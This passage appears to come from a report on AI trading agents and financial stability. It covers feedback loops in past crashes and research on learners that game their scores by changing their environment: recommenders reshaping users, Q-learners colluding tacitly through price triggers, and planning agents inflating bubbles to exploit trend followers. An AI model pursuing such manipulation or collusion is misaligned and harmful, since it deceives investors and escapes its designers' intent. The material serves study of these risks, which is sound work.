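The finding that the number of AI providers made no difference conflicts with a common warning. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve, argues mathematically that a shared foundation model exposes all its users to a common risk, and that adding more agents can't reduce this risk below a certain minimum. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, has raised concerns about traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed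 Bank Runs* (2026). Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England warns more broadly in *Agents of change* (2026) that agents could amplify volatility if they respond similarly to the same triggers, which could result from similar models or identical risk rules.

Kohli agrees that the models are alike but argues that this mostly distorts the prices of stocks relative to one another, rather than driving down the whole market. An agent that comes to prefer one stock buys it and sells others, so even if a million agents agree, there is little net selling across the market. A risk rule, by contrast, sells some of everything. When Kohli made the agents act more strongly on their views, price distortions between stocks rose from 327 to 445 bp, while the tail loss for the whole index stayed about the same (195 bp before, 186 bp after).

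More similar views even seemed to reduce market-wide losses slightly, because of the square-root law. Suppose agents have bought four units of one stock and sold four units of another, so that their impacts are +2 and −2. If a risk rule then sells one unit of each, the impacts become about +1.73 and −2.24, and the average price falls by about 0.25. Without the earlier trades, the same sales would have moved both impacts from 0 to −1, and the average price would have fallen by 1. When Kohli made impact proportional to order size, this benefit mostly disappeared, but similar views still didn't increase market-wide losses.

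The two sides rely on different kinds of evidence. Nagaraj and Lee's argument establishes a minimum risk from a shared model, but the size of that risk in a real market depends on what the agents do with the model's output. Ross and colleagues measured the similarity of real language models, but their simulated market has only one asset, so a mistaken view of that asset is a mistaken view of the whole market. Kohli's market has 20 stocks, but its agents follow programmed rules instead of using a language model. The agents also mostly judge stocks relative to one another, so the finding that their views don't cause market-wide selling is partly a result of that design.

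In another of Kohli's experiments, the agents' views concerned all stocks at once. When a false piece of bad news reached every provider, the agents pushed the index down by about 122 bp. The fall was 105 bp when the news reached only the dominant provider, which had 80% of clients, and 19 bp when it reached only one of ten equal providers. Having many providers therefore helps when one model fails, but not when all the models make the same mistake or when the selling comes from risk rules.

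Real language models may also be more inclined to sell everything than Kohli's agents are. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) simulated traders run by language models and found that they often sold their whole position in a single round. In one simulated crash, 400 agents based on DeepSeek deepened the fall from 9.2% to 12.9%. When the agents represented different types of investor, the proportion that sold after an alarming headline dropped from 100% to 67%, because buy-and-hold and value investors kept their shares. Varying the agents' instructions therefore reduced selling, whereas more personal views slightly increased the tail loss in Kohli's market.

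The Bank of England reports that hedge funds cutting their borrowing amplified a sharp fall in AI-related shares after the US midterm elections in November 2026, and that similar selling contributed to a rise in French government borrowing costs. Many of the funds in government bond markets pursue similar strategies. As in August 2007, funds held similar positions and were under pressure to sell at the same time, so we can't tell from these cases which mattered more.

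The disagreement affects what regulators should monitor. Kohli tested several possible warning signs in 240 simulated economies with randomly chosen settings, using the first half of each run to forecast tail losses in the second. The concentration of AI providers did not help forecast these losses. A measure that applies the square-root law to the agents' typical combined order explained 56% of the variation in them. To calculate it, a regulator would need the agents' total net orders, which no single firm can see, but not individual clients' orders.

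Experiments with language models as portfolio managers could test Kohli's explanation more directly. In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, started one such experiment with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. *Project Logos* (2026) compares language-model managers with rule-based ones in the same simulated market, to find out what makes their decisions more or less alike, including under stress. BIS has not yet reported results. If the language-model managers all moved into cash after the same news, without a risk rule requiring it, that would be evidence that similar models can cause market-wide selling by themselves.

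## How automated selling can feed on itself

Sales by leveraged funds or bots with risk rules can prompt more sales, so prices can fall much further than the news that started the fall would explain.

### Damping and amplifying feedback

A bot that estimates what a share is worth will buy when the price drops below its estimate, which reverses part of the fall (*damping feedback*). A bot with a rule to reduce its holdings after a loss will sell, which makes the fall larger (*amplifying feedback*). Some traders also choose to sell during a fall. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) gives the example of a trader who expects others to sell heavily and so sells first, even though the asset is already cheap.

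The *feedback gain*, g, is the further price move, as a fraction of the first, that reactions to the first move produce. If bad news lowers a price by 2% and g is 0.5, the reactions lower it by another 1%. Reactions to that 1% lower it by 0.5%, and so on. For a first shock s,

total move = s + gs + g²s + … = s / (1 − g)

| Feedback gain | Total fall after a 2% shock |
|---|---|
| −0.5 (damping) | 1.3% |
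| 0 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 4% |
| 0.8 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 20% |
| 1 | no finite sum |

At g = 1, every round of selling lowers the price as much as the first shock did, and the fall continues until the sellers have nothing left to sell or new buyers arrive. Raising g from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.2 percentage points to the fall, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 10. The gain in a market could therefore rise for years with little visible effect.

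Volatility is a poor guide to g. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) compares two model markets with the same volatility and trading volume. In one, traders' reactions push each price change in the direction of the last one (amplifying feedback). In the other, they push equally hard in the opposite direction (damping feedback). If this push is as large as the typical effect of news, an unbroken run of falls lasts 6.3 periods on average with amplifying feedback and 1.2 with damping feedback.

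The two markets differ in the order of their price changes. With amplifying feedback, the price change after a fall is another fall more than half the time. If the push is only a tenth as large as the typical effect of news, Aldridge's formula implies that about 2,700 observations are enough to tell the two markets apart with at most a 5% chance of error.

### What makes the gain larger

The gain depends on how much people sell after a fall and on how far their selling moves the price:

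g = (dollars sold after each 1% fall) / (dollars of selling that lower the price by 1%)

The top of the fraction grows with the amount of money under selling rules. In the 1980s, many pension funds used *portfolio insurance*, in which a fund follows a computer model to move from shares into cash as the market falls. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the 1987 crash, found that a fund following a typical model would sell more than 20% of its portfolio after a 10% fall in the market, or about 2% for each 1% fall. The task force estimated that $60–90 billion was managed under such rules by October 1987, after growing more than fourfold that year.

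The table below uses these selling rules with invented figures for liquidity.

| Money under selling rules | Selling that lowers the price by 1% | Gain | Fall after a 2% shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | $2.4 billion | 0.125 | 2.3% |
| $60 billion | $2.4 billion | 0.5 | 4% |
| $60 billion | $1.5 billion | 0.8 | 10% |
| $60 billion | $1.2 billion | 1 | no finite sum |

Between the first two rows, the money under selling rules grows fourfold and the extra fall grows sevenfold, from 0.3 to 2 percentage points.

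The calculation assumes that price impact is proportional to the amount sold. If impact followed the square-root law and liquidity stayed the same, each further dollar of selling would move the price by less than the one before, and the total fall would always be finite. But liquidity usually shrinks during a fall, which tends to make each dollar of selling move the price more.

One reason buying shrinks during a sell-off is that market makers limit how much they hold. A long run of sell orders leaves them with more and more shares that are losing value. They then buy only at a much lower price, or stop buying. Higher volatility also makes each share riskier to hold. Market makers withdrew capital in this way in August 2007.

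In Aldridge's model, market makers all leave at once when trend traders commit enough capital. The trend traders profit by trading ahead of a crowd that follows the latest price move. As they put in more money, trends last longer, and market makers lose more by trading against those trends. Each market maker who leaves makes trends longer still, so the rest soon leave too. In a worked example, the market makers leave when the trend traders' capital reaches 0.51 on the model's scale, and they don't return until it has dropped below 0.21.

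### October 1987

The crash began with news from outside the market. On Wednesday 14 October 1987, the US government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than expected, and members of Congress filed a bill to remove tax benefits for corporate takeovers. Share prices fell, which triggered sell signals from the portfolio insurance models.

Most portfolio insurers sold *index futures*, contracts whose value follows a share index, because these were quicker and cheaper to trade than the shares. According to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, they sold futures equivalent to $530 million of shares on Wednesday, $965 million on Thursday and $2.1 billion on Friday. By then the market had fallen about 10%. Under their models, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one adviser told a client to sell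 70% of its remaining shares. Other traders could see that more sales were coming and sold first, as in Hall's example.

On Monday 19 October, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by 22.6%. Portfolio insurers sold about $4 billion of futures, over 40% of the futures volume that didn't come from market makers. Three of them also sold nearly $2 billion of shares. One institution sent the New York Stock Exchange 13 batches of share sales, each worth just under $100 million.

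The selling spread between markets through *index arbitrage*. When futures became cheaper than the shares they represented, arbitrageurs bought futures and sold shares, which pushed share prices down too. After about 2 p.m., delays in the exchange's order system discouraged this trade. Arbitrageurs then bought fewer futures, which ended the day down 29%.

Buyers had far too little money to absorb the selling. The New York exchange relied on *specialists*, dealers responsible for orderly trading in particular stocks. They had at most $3 billion to spend that morning, and nearly $21 billion of shares were traded that day. Carlson (2007), in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, adds that traders with losing futures positions faced demands for about ten times as much cash as usual, which probably left some traders less able to buy. The task force blamed an "illusion of liquidity",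 meaning that portfolio insurers had adopted strategies that required far more buyers than the market could supply.

Regulators disagreed about how much portfolio insurance mattered. Carlson recounts that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees US share trading, thought portfolio insurance might have distorted prices and discouraged buyers. The acting chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the futures regulator, said trading records didn't fit the theory that futures and shares had driven each other down in a spiral. Portfolio insurers sold about $6 billion on Monday by the task force's figures, only around 15% of the $41 billion traded in the two markets.

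In *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*, Shiller (1988) doubts that the computer models were decisive in the 1987 crash. In a survey just after the crash, 5.5% of institutional investors said they used portfolio insurance, but 10.2% had some policy of selling after losses. Shiller argues that many users of portfolio insurance might have sold anyway, because investors don't need a computer to know that selling reduces risk. About half of the institutional investors said they had thought or talked about the 1929 crash in the days before the 1987 crash.

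Shiller's evidence weighs more against blaming computers for the crash than against blaming feedback. The feedback gain includes all selling prompted by falling prices, with or without a model, and Shiller concludes that the immediate cause of Monday's crash was a response to earlier price declines. Portfolio insurance made some of that selling automatic and insensitive to price. Nobody can tell from these records how large the fall would have been without it.

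### The crash of 6 May 2010

By the afternoon of 6 May 2010, worries about European government debt had already lowered US share indices by more than 4%. They then fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, according to the official summary reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). The staffs of the CFTC and the SEC issued the main official account that September, listed on the CFTC's page *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes that account at length and adds an analysis of every trade in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index.

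At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against further losses. Its algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The Trade's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun* reports that the company had sold a similar number of contracts once in the previous twelve months. That time, its algorithm took account of price and time as well as volume, people handled some of the trades, and the sale took five hours. On 6 May, the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in less than 14 minutes.

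A rule based on volume can create its own feedback loop. If traders who buy from the algorithm quickly resell to each other, those trades count as volume, and the algorithm sells more. As an invented example, suppose each contract it sells changes hands five times within a minute. Those trades raise the next minute's sales by 5 × 9% = 45% of the first minute's sales. With about 11 trades per contract, the resales alone would keep the algorithm selling at about the same rate. CNNMoney (2010) reports the official finding that the algorithm sent more sell orders as volume rose.

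Some of the first buyers were *high-frequency traders*, firms whose computers buy and sell many times a second and rarely hold much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Prices fell much further as they sold.

By 2:45:28, fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders remained in the E-mini order book, less than 1% of the amount at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading for five seconds, though traders could still send and cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover, and by 3:08 it was almost back to its level before the drop.

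Many individual shares kept falling after the pause. Some investors had left standing orders to sell if a price dropped below a set level, and these orders now reached a market with few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels.

### The dispute over the cause

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some in the industry doubted the official account. Critics noted that the order was small compared with total trading. E-mini volume on 6 May was more than double the average of the previous three days, which was about 2.4 million contracts a day, and the planned sale was less than 2% of the volume on 6 May. The exchange defended the order as a legitimate hedge and said that investors were obviously pessimistic before it began.

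But volume is misleading here because much of it came from traders who bought and resold within minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues separated out accounts that ended the day having mainly bought or mainly sold, which probably belonged to longer-term investors. As prices fell, the sellers in this group sold 33,944 more contracts than the buyers bought. The algorithm's 35,000 contracts roughly equaled this imbalance.

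The square-root law roughly estimates how far the order could have lowered the price by itself. A sale of 35,000 contracts is about 1.5% of ordinary daily volume. Even with a high daily volatility of 4%, the law predicts a fall of about 0.5%, and the actual fall was at least ten times as large. If this order had been the only shock and feedback had caused the rest, g would have been about 0.9. That is probably too high, because other people were also reacting to the news from Europe and because the law describes ordinary days, when new buy orders keep arriving.

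Other researchers stress different parts of the sequence. Kirilenko and colleagues cite one study that found unusual trading patterns in the hours before the crash, and another that suggests the normal link between the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index may have broken down. The market data firm Nanex argued that the large seller never sent orders for immediate execution, but Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen examined the seller's trades and found that half of its orders were market orders, which are meant to execute immediately.

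Kirilenko and colleagues also tested whether high-frequency traders changed their behaviour while prices fell. The relation between price changes and these traders' holdings was not significantly different from that on the previous days, which is evidence against a sudden change in how they traded. But their usual way of trading included a strict limit on holdings. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500.

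Most plausibly, a large order reached a nervous market with few buyers, and other programs made the fall worse by behaving normally. The company's earlier five-hour sale suggests that the order's size alone was not enough to cause the fall. It doesn't show whether the rule that hurried the sale mattered more than the nervous market, because both were different on 6 May.

### Knight Capital: feedback or malfunction?

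On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes, according to the Future of Life Institute. The SEC later put the loss at more than $460 million. A faulty software update had affected the program that sent customers' orders to exchanges. According to the announcement reprinted in CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, the program could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more.

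The program sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212. By the time Knight stopped it, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 stocks, as Courthouse News reports. Finextra says the orders disturbed the prices of more than 140 stocks.

Knight's software changed the market it traded in, so the price changes fit the broad definition of an interaction effect. But a malfunction caused them, and the faulty program would have sent the same orders if prices had stayed still. In the formula, Knight caused a large first shock s, and its program added nothing to g.

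The distinction affects which tests could have prevented the damage. A realistic trial with a single customer order could have exposed Knight's fault, because the program would have continued buying or selling after filling it. The SEC found that before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error. A trial sale of one E-mini contract would have shown the 2010 algorithm working as intended. Its effect on the market depended on how much it sold, how many buyers were present and what other programs did.

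The two cases also differ in their remedies. Knight could fix its code, and a firm with as much money but working software would not have caused the same losses. In 2010, the seller could have chosen a more cautious rule, but the high-frequency traders' limits on holdings sensibly protected them against losses. Removing those limits might have slowed the fall, but could have bankrupted the traders. A cap on how much a program can trade would reduce the damage in both cases, whether or not anyone had found a fault.

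### Liquidity on ordinary days and under stress

Automated traders also supply liquidity. In the three days before the 2010 crash, 16 high-frequency trading accounts made up 34% of E-mini volume, and about half of their volume came from orders waiting in the order book.

High-frequency traders also removed liquidity when prices were about to change. They normally accounted for 34% of the buying that took offers at the best price, but 58% just before the price rose. Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that these firms react to new information faster than others and buy from slower traders who haven't yet updated their prices. This is profitable for the fast firms but makes it more costly for everyone else to leave orders waiting.

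Trading volume therefore overstates how much selling such firms can absorb. On ordinary days, the 16 accounts together traded roughly 820,000 contracts, about 200 times the most they ever held at once. On 6 May, total volume more than doubled, so they traded more contracts than usual even though their share of volume fell to 29%. But they didn't increase their capacity to hold what others wanted to sell.

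This limit has causes other than automation. The specialists of 1987 were people with a duty to keep trading orderly, and many tried to support prices until their losses made it impossible. In one example from Aldridge's model, market makers shorten the average run of falls from 2.6 periods to 2.0. In the model, they slow the start of a trend but have no effect on one that is already established. The benefits on ordinary days and the danger in a crash can therefore both be real, so a study of ordinary days would be weak evidence about a crash.

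### An experiment with three kinds of trading agent

Whether a learning agent damps or amplifies price moves may depend on what its designers reward. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of agent on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. All learned by trial and error, and each could hold none, half or all of its maximum position.

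The *arbitrageur* earned a reward for profit, minus penalties for volatile returns and frequent trading. The *manipulator* earned a bonus for trading often, a crude proxy for practices such as trading ahead of other people's orders. The *herd-follower* earned a bonus for holding more after prices rose and less after they fell.

Aldridge and colleagues counted an hour as stressful when an agent's own return was below −2%. Herd-followers had the most frequent but shortest periods of stress, while manipulators had the fewest and longest. Arbitrageurs had a moderate number, and their returns were the steadiest relative to risk, although the active ones also had the highest volatility.

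These results don't show which agents would stabilise a market, because the agents trained separately and their trades had no effect on prices. The evaluation covered about 1,750 hours per currency, with one training run per configuration. The researchers compared the results by looking at graphs. On two of the currencies, one version of the arbitrageur learned to hold nothing.

Aldridge's later paper shows why the herd-followers' short periods of stress are misleading. These agents sell half of their maximum position after each hour of falling prices, so they hold nothing after at most two such hours, and their stress ends even if the market keeps falling. But if their trades did move prices, the same sales would make the market's fall last longer. An individual firm could see its own losses end quickly and conclude that its rule was safe.

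Aldridge also proves that, in a model market with no outside price to trade against, a profit-seeking trader who pays fees never gains by betting against the herd. Joining the herd can be profitable, and becomes more so as others join. An arbitrageur that looks stable when trained alone may therefore learn to amplify price moves when it trades alongside traders that follow the herd. In a real market, traders who compare prices between exchanges could dampen some of these moves, an effect the model leaves out.

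The cryptocurrency prices themselves show no significant net feedback from one hour to the next over nearly two years. Periods of hourly losses above 2% lasted 1.09–1.13 hours on average, only slightly longer than the 1.02–1.04 hours expected if such hours occurred independently. Aldridge attributes the difference to volatile hours tending to cluster. But a two-year average could hide feedback that appears only during a crash, and hourly prices would barely record a crash like that of May 2010, when the E-mini fell and almost fully recovered in 36 minutes.

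## When a model profits from the change it causes

In May 2010, a mutual fund company used an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts. As a side effect, the algorithm helped to lower the price the company received. Other models score better because of the changes they cause, and training can then teach them to cause more of these changes.

In both cases, the price record may show the same sequence, in which a bot buys, the price rises, and the bot later sells. A designer could tell the cases apart by continuing the bot's training with a score that no longer rewards the rise. The bot would keep buying if the rise was only a side effect, but would gradually stop if it had learned to buy because the rise improved its score.

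Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term "accidental steering" for cases where several agents together change a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate. Krueger and colleagues studied models that learn to change their environment because doing so raises their score. Their main example is a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better, as its designers intend, or by changing its audience so that their clicks are easier to predict.

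### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would raise the score. It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up that behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* if not. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

Suppose a firm scores a bot every evening on the value of its shares at the day's closing price. Buying more of those shares just before the close raises that price, so the scoring rewards this. A bot trained only on recorded prices would never learn to do it, because its purchases don't change the records. A bot trained by trial and error in a live market could learn it, but might still not do so, for instance because ordinary price movements obscure the benefit.

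Hiding an incentive can therefore be a useful but fragile safeguard. An engineer who doesn't know that the fixed records hide the incentive could reveal it by switching training methods, without changing how the model is scored.

### Two tests from 2020

A learner may fail to pursue an incentive because of bad luck or too little training. Krueger and colleagues therefore built environments so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it.

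In one prediction test, a model forecasts two random numbers each round. Both average zero, so forecasting zero for both gives the lowest expected error in any single round. But if the forecast for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round, which makes it easy to predict. A forecast just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and removes σ² from it in the next, where σ² is the variance of the first number. Over many rounds, exaggerating the second forecast therefore lowers the total expected error whenever σ² is above 0.25.

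Learners trained in the ordinary way, to reduce error in the current round, passed this test. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners at once, regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, and randomly varies settings such as the speed of learning. With large populations, the learners often failed the test, although they were scored in the same way as before.

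The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns ½ more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −½. The researchers set the learners to count only the current reward, so defecting is the intended behaviour. A learner that cooperates gives up reward now to improve its future conditions, which the training was meant to prevent.

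Ordinary learners almost always defected. Population-based training often produced cooperation, especially with large populations and short intervals between selections. It did so even when selection followed every round and so considered only one round's reward. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so its reward tends to be higher, and selection copies it. Krueger and colleagues confirmed that a longer time horizon can also produce cooperation. They replaced population-based training with a method that added up rewards over the whole interval, and cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one round.

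Q-learning sometimes failed without any selection step. In three of five runs, the learner cooperated in about 80–90% of rounds. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it. If previous moves were random, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½. But a learner mostly repeats its previous move, so cooperation mostly earns 0 and defection mostly earns −½. When it defects once after a run of cooperation, it earns ½, and defection gets the higher estimate. It then defects again, earns −½, and soon goes back to cooperating. The two estimates stay close, and the learner keeps cooperating most of the time without looking ahead.

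### The news recommender

The third environment was a simulated news site. In each round a user visits, the recommender chooses which type of article to show at the top, and the user clicks on something. Seeing a type of article always makes users of that type more interested in it. Users become more likely to return if they like the top article and less likely if they don't. The recommender therefore changes its users whether or not training has taught it to.

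Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, using the same random numbers for both sets. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, changed their audiences faster, and changed their users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred rounds, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of user.

The ordinary recommenders also changed their users as a side effect, so Krueger and colleagues isolated the extra change by comparing recommenders of equal accuracy. Those with population-based training caused less change than ordinary ones below about 60% accuracy, and more above it. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong performers could pick up the revealed incentive. But a uniform audience is easier to predict, so some of the accuracy may come from the change in users rather than from skill.

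These are toy environments, and the 60% figure applies only to this one. But they show that changing the training method, while keeping the same score and environment, can turn a side effect into something the learner pursues.

### Context swapping

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*. They train each learner in its own copy of the environment and move it to a different copy after every round. A learner that cooperates then improves the next round for the learner that takes its place. Population-based training copies the learners that score better than the others, so a learner that helps the others is less likely to be kept.

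Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also worked for Q-learning, where it breaks the link between a learner's last move and its current reward.

It did not work in the news recommender. This may be because all the learners change their audiences in similar ways, so each one arrives at an audience that the others have already made easier to predict.

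A trading firm would find context swapping hard to use, because it needs separate copies of the environment that don't influence each other, and there is only one market for a given share. The firm could rotate its bots between different shares, but if all the bots had learned to push prices in the same way, each would still benefit from the others' pushes.

### When pushing a price pays

For the bot scored at the closing price, this kind of incentive grows with scale. Suppose it holds the stock from the earlier examples, which trades $1 billion a day with a daily volatility of 200 bp, and just before the close it buys more shares worth 2.5% of its holdings. With $10,000 of shares, it buys $250 more. Under the square-root law, this raises the closing price by 0.1 bp and adds 10 cents to the score. With $100 million of shares, it buys $2.5 million more, which raises the price by 10 bp and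 adds $100,000. Holdings 10,000 times as large therefore produce a gain a million times as large.

The large bot can also learn the trick far more easily. Its push on the price is 100 times as big, so it needs only one ten-thousandth as many attempts to distinguish that push from ordinary price movements. The small bot has almost no incentive to use the trick and would find it almost impossible to learn.

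This gain exists only on paper. To turn it into cash, the bot would have to sell everything, which would push the price back down. Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, asked when a trader with no special knowledge of an asset can still profit from a *round trip*, a series of trades that buy and sell equal amounts of the asset. They define *price manipulation* as a round trip with a positive expected profit. If the effect of trades on prices doesn't vary over time, the lasting part of that effect must be proportional to order size. Otherwise, round trips could earn unlimited expected profits. The temporary part doesn't have to be proportional.

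Suppose, in the earlier example of many small purchases and one big sale, that an order for n lots permanently moves the price by √n cents and trades at the new price. A trader buys 100 lots one at a time. Each purchase raises the price by a cent, so the trader pays an average of 50.5 cents above the starting price and leaves the price a dollar higher. Selling all 100 lots in one order then lowers the price by only 10 cents, so the trader receives 90 cents above the starting price and makes 39.5 cents a share. If impact were proportional to order size, the same sale would lower the price by a full dollar, and the trader would lose 50.5 cents a share.

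This plan loses money with five lots or fewer, even in the exploitable market. The measured square-root law doesn't by itself create such an opportunity, because Huberman and Stanzl's condition applies only to lasting impact, and much of the impact the law describes fades.

### Profiting from people who follow the price

Huberman and Stanzl treat everyone else's orders as random. Real markets also contain people who buy because the price has risen, and a bot can sell to them. Suppose a bot's purchases raise a price by 1%, trend followers then raise it by another 0.5%, and the bot sells. If its impact is lasting and proportional to size, the bot pays on average 0.5% more than the starting price and receives on average 1% more. It makes 0.5% before fees, and the followers are left with shares worth less than they paid. In terms of the feedback gain g, the plan is profitable when

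g × push > trading costs

With g at 0.5 and costs of 10 bp, the bot has to move the price by more than 20 bp to profit. In the example stock, that takes an order of about $10 million. The calculation assumes that the followers react before the bot sells and keep their shares while it does.

Automatic risk rules create a similar opportunity. *Dynamic Arbitrage from Price-Based Risk Constraints* (Nicolai and Risteska, 2025) shows that a market can meet Huberman and Stanzl's condition and still be open to manipulation if enough money follows a rule based on recent prices. For example, a trader can raise measured volatility by making the price jump and fall back, then profit when funds with a volatility target have to sell. This works best in calm markets, where a small jump raises measured volatility most.

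Nicolai and Risteska calculated how much money can be invested under such a rule before manipulation becomes possible. For a rule covering one risky asset, their cautious limit is holdings worth 0.165 days of trading volume. For a fund whose shares trade $5 billion a day, that is $825 million. If holdings equal a full day's volume, the market fails their test in 67% of the conditions they simulated, and in 79–94% if the rule covers several assets.

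In this model, the manipulator's own trades can be arbitrarily small, but the money following the rule must be large. A tiny push would earn a tiny profit, which any fixed cost would wipe out. The claim about scale therefore needs amending for markets, because other people's adoption of a rule can make pushing profitable for a trader who is not especially large. These results are calculated from estimates of price impact and are not evidence that anyone has made such trades.

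### Two traders that learn to hold back

Traders can also profit by moving the price less. Suppose two traders both know that a share is worth $10 more than its price, and each share they buy raises the price by 10 cents. The formulas in Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, then give these results:

| | Shares each buys | Price rise | Profit each |
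|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 33.3 | $6.67 | $111 |
| Both hold back, like a cartel | 25 | $5.00 | $125 |
| One breaks ranks | 37.5 and 25 | $6.25 | $141 and $94 |

Both traders earn more if both hold back, but either can earn even more in the short run by not holding back while the other does. People usually need to communicate to maintain this arrangement. Dou and colleagues tested whether learning programs also need to.

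The researchers extended Kyle's model to a market that repeats, with a new asset in each period. Two identical Q-learners trade alongside noise traders, a market maker, and investors who respond to the price but not to news about value. Each Q-learner's only inputs are the current asset's value and the previous asset's value and price. The two can't communicate, and neither is given any information about having a rival. They ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, and continued each one until neither learner had changed its strategy for a million periods.

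When there was little noise trading and many investors ignored news, the learners' profits were about three quarters of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. A perfect cartel of two earns only 12.5% more than two competitors, so the learners earned about 10% more than they would have by competing.

The last price made this possible. A larger rise than usual is a sign that somebody traded more than the cartel amount, as in the last row of the table. Dou and colleagues tested the learners' reaction by forcing one of them to trade more for a single period. It earned more than usual while the other lost money. In the next period both traded aggressively and earned less, and afterwards they held back again. Economists call this a *price-trigger strategy*, in which the threat of a costly punishment keeps each trader from exceeding the cartel amount. When the researchers hid the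 last price from the learners, the extra profit from holding back disappeared.

With a lot of noise trading, the learners also earned more than competitors would, but for a different reason. After a bad loss, a Q-learner stops using the strategy that led to it, so its estimate of that strategy stays too low even if the loss was bad luck. After a lucky gain, it keeps using the strategy, and further results correct the estimate. Because aggressive trades have more variable results, this process removes too many aggressive strategies over time. In this setting, the learners didn't respond to price shocks or punish each other. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

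Unlike the learners in the 2020 tests, these were openly designed to value future profits, but nobody programmed them to coordinate. Collusion also depends on scale differently from crowding. In Dou and colleagues' theory, price-trigger collusion is stronger with fewer informed traders, so a few large bots are a greater danger than thousands of small ones.

### Planning agents and trend followers

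The learners in that study only react to what has already happened. In follow-up work, the same researchers gave them a planning module that anticipates how today's trades will affect tomorrow's market. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes planning as a way for informed AI speculators to coordinate and manipulate investors who chase price trends.

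The simulated market in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) contains a few informed speculators, trend followers who buy after rises and sell after falls, and arbitrageurs with limited means to correct mispricing. The planning agents learn to respond to good news by buying until the price is well above the asset's new value, which attracts the trend followers, and then selling as the price comes back down. Neither competing traders nor the simpler learners produce this pattern.

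*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) gives two reasons why this kind of coordination is harder than holding back. First, once a large bubble exists, each speculator does better by selling before the others, so the plan tends to collapse just before it would become profitable. Second, if one speculator defects and stops the bubble from forming, the others can do little to punish the defector. The agents nevertheless found a workable arrangement, based on a more elaborate version of the price trigger.

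They converged on creating bubbles when trend-following was strong, which fits the simpler calculation above, where the profit from a push is proportional to g. This dependence on strong trend-following also limits where the result applies. Aldridge found no significant net feedback from one hour to the next in cryptocurrency prices, so an agent that tried to create bubbles by exploiting hourly trend followers there would probably have gained little on average.

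### The means appear only at scale

These studies bear on a wider concern that an AI model can achieve the score its designers chose by means they never intended. When a designer scores a bot on profit, the training process determines how the bot makes that profit. As Krueger and colleagues put it, a score specifies the ends, and the choice of learning algorithm helps to specify the means.

Scale matters because a small bot lacks some of these means. A bot with $10,000 earns practically nothing by pushing a price, so there is no incentive for the training method to hide. A trial at that size would therefore show no manipulation, whether or not the method would hide the incentive from a bot with $100 million. If the bot keeps learning as its capital grows, its behaviour could change even though nobody has changed its code or its score.

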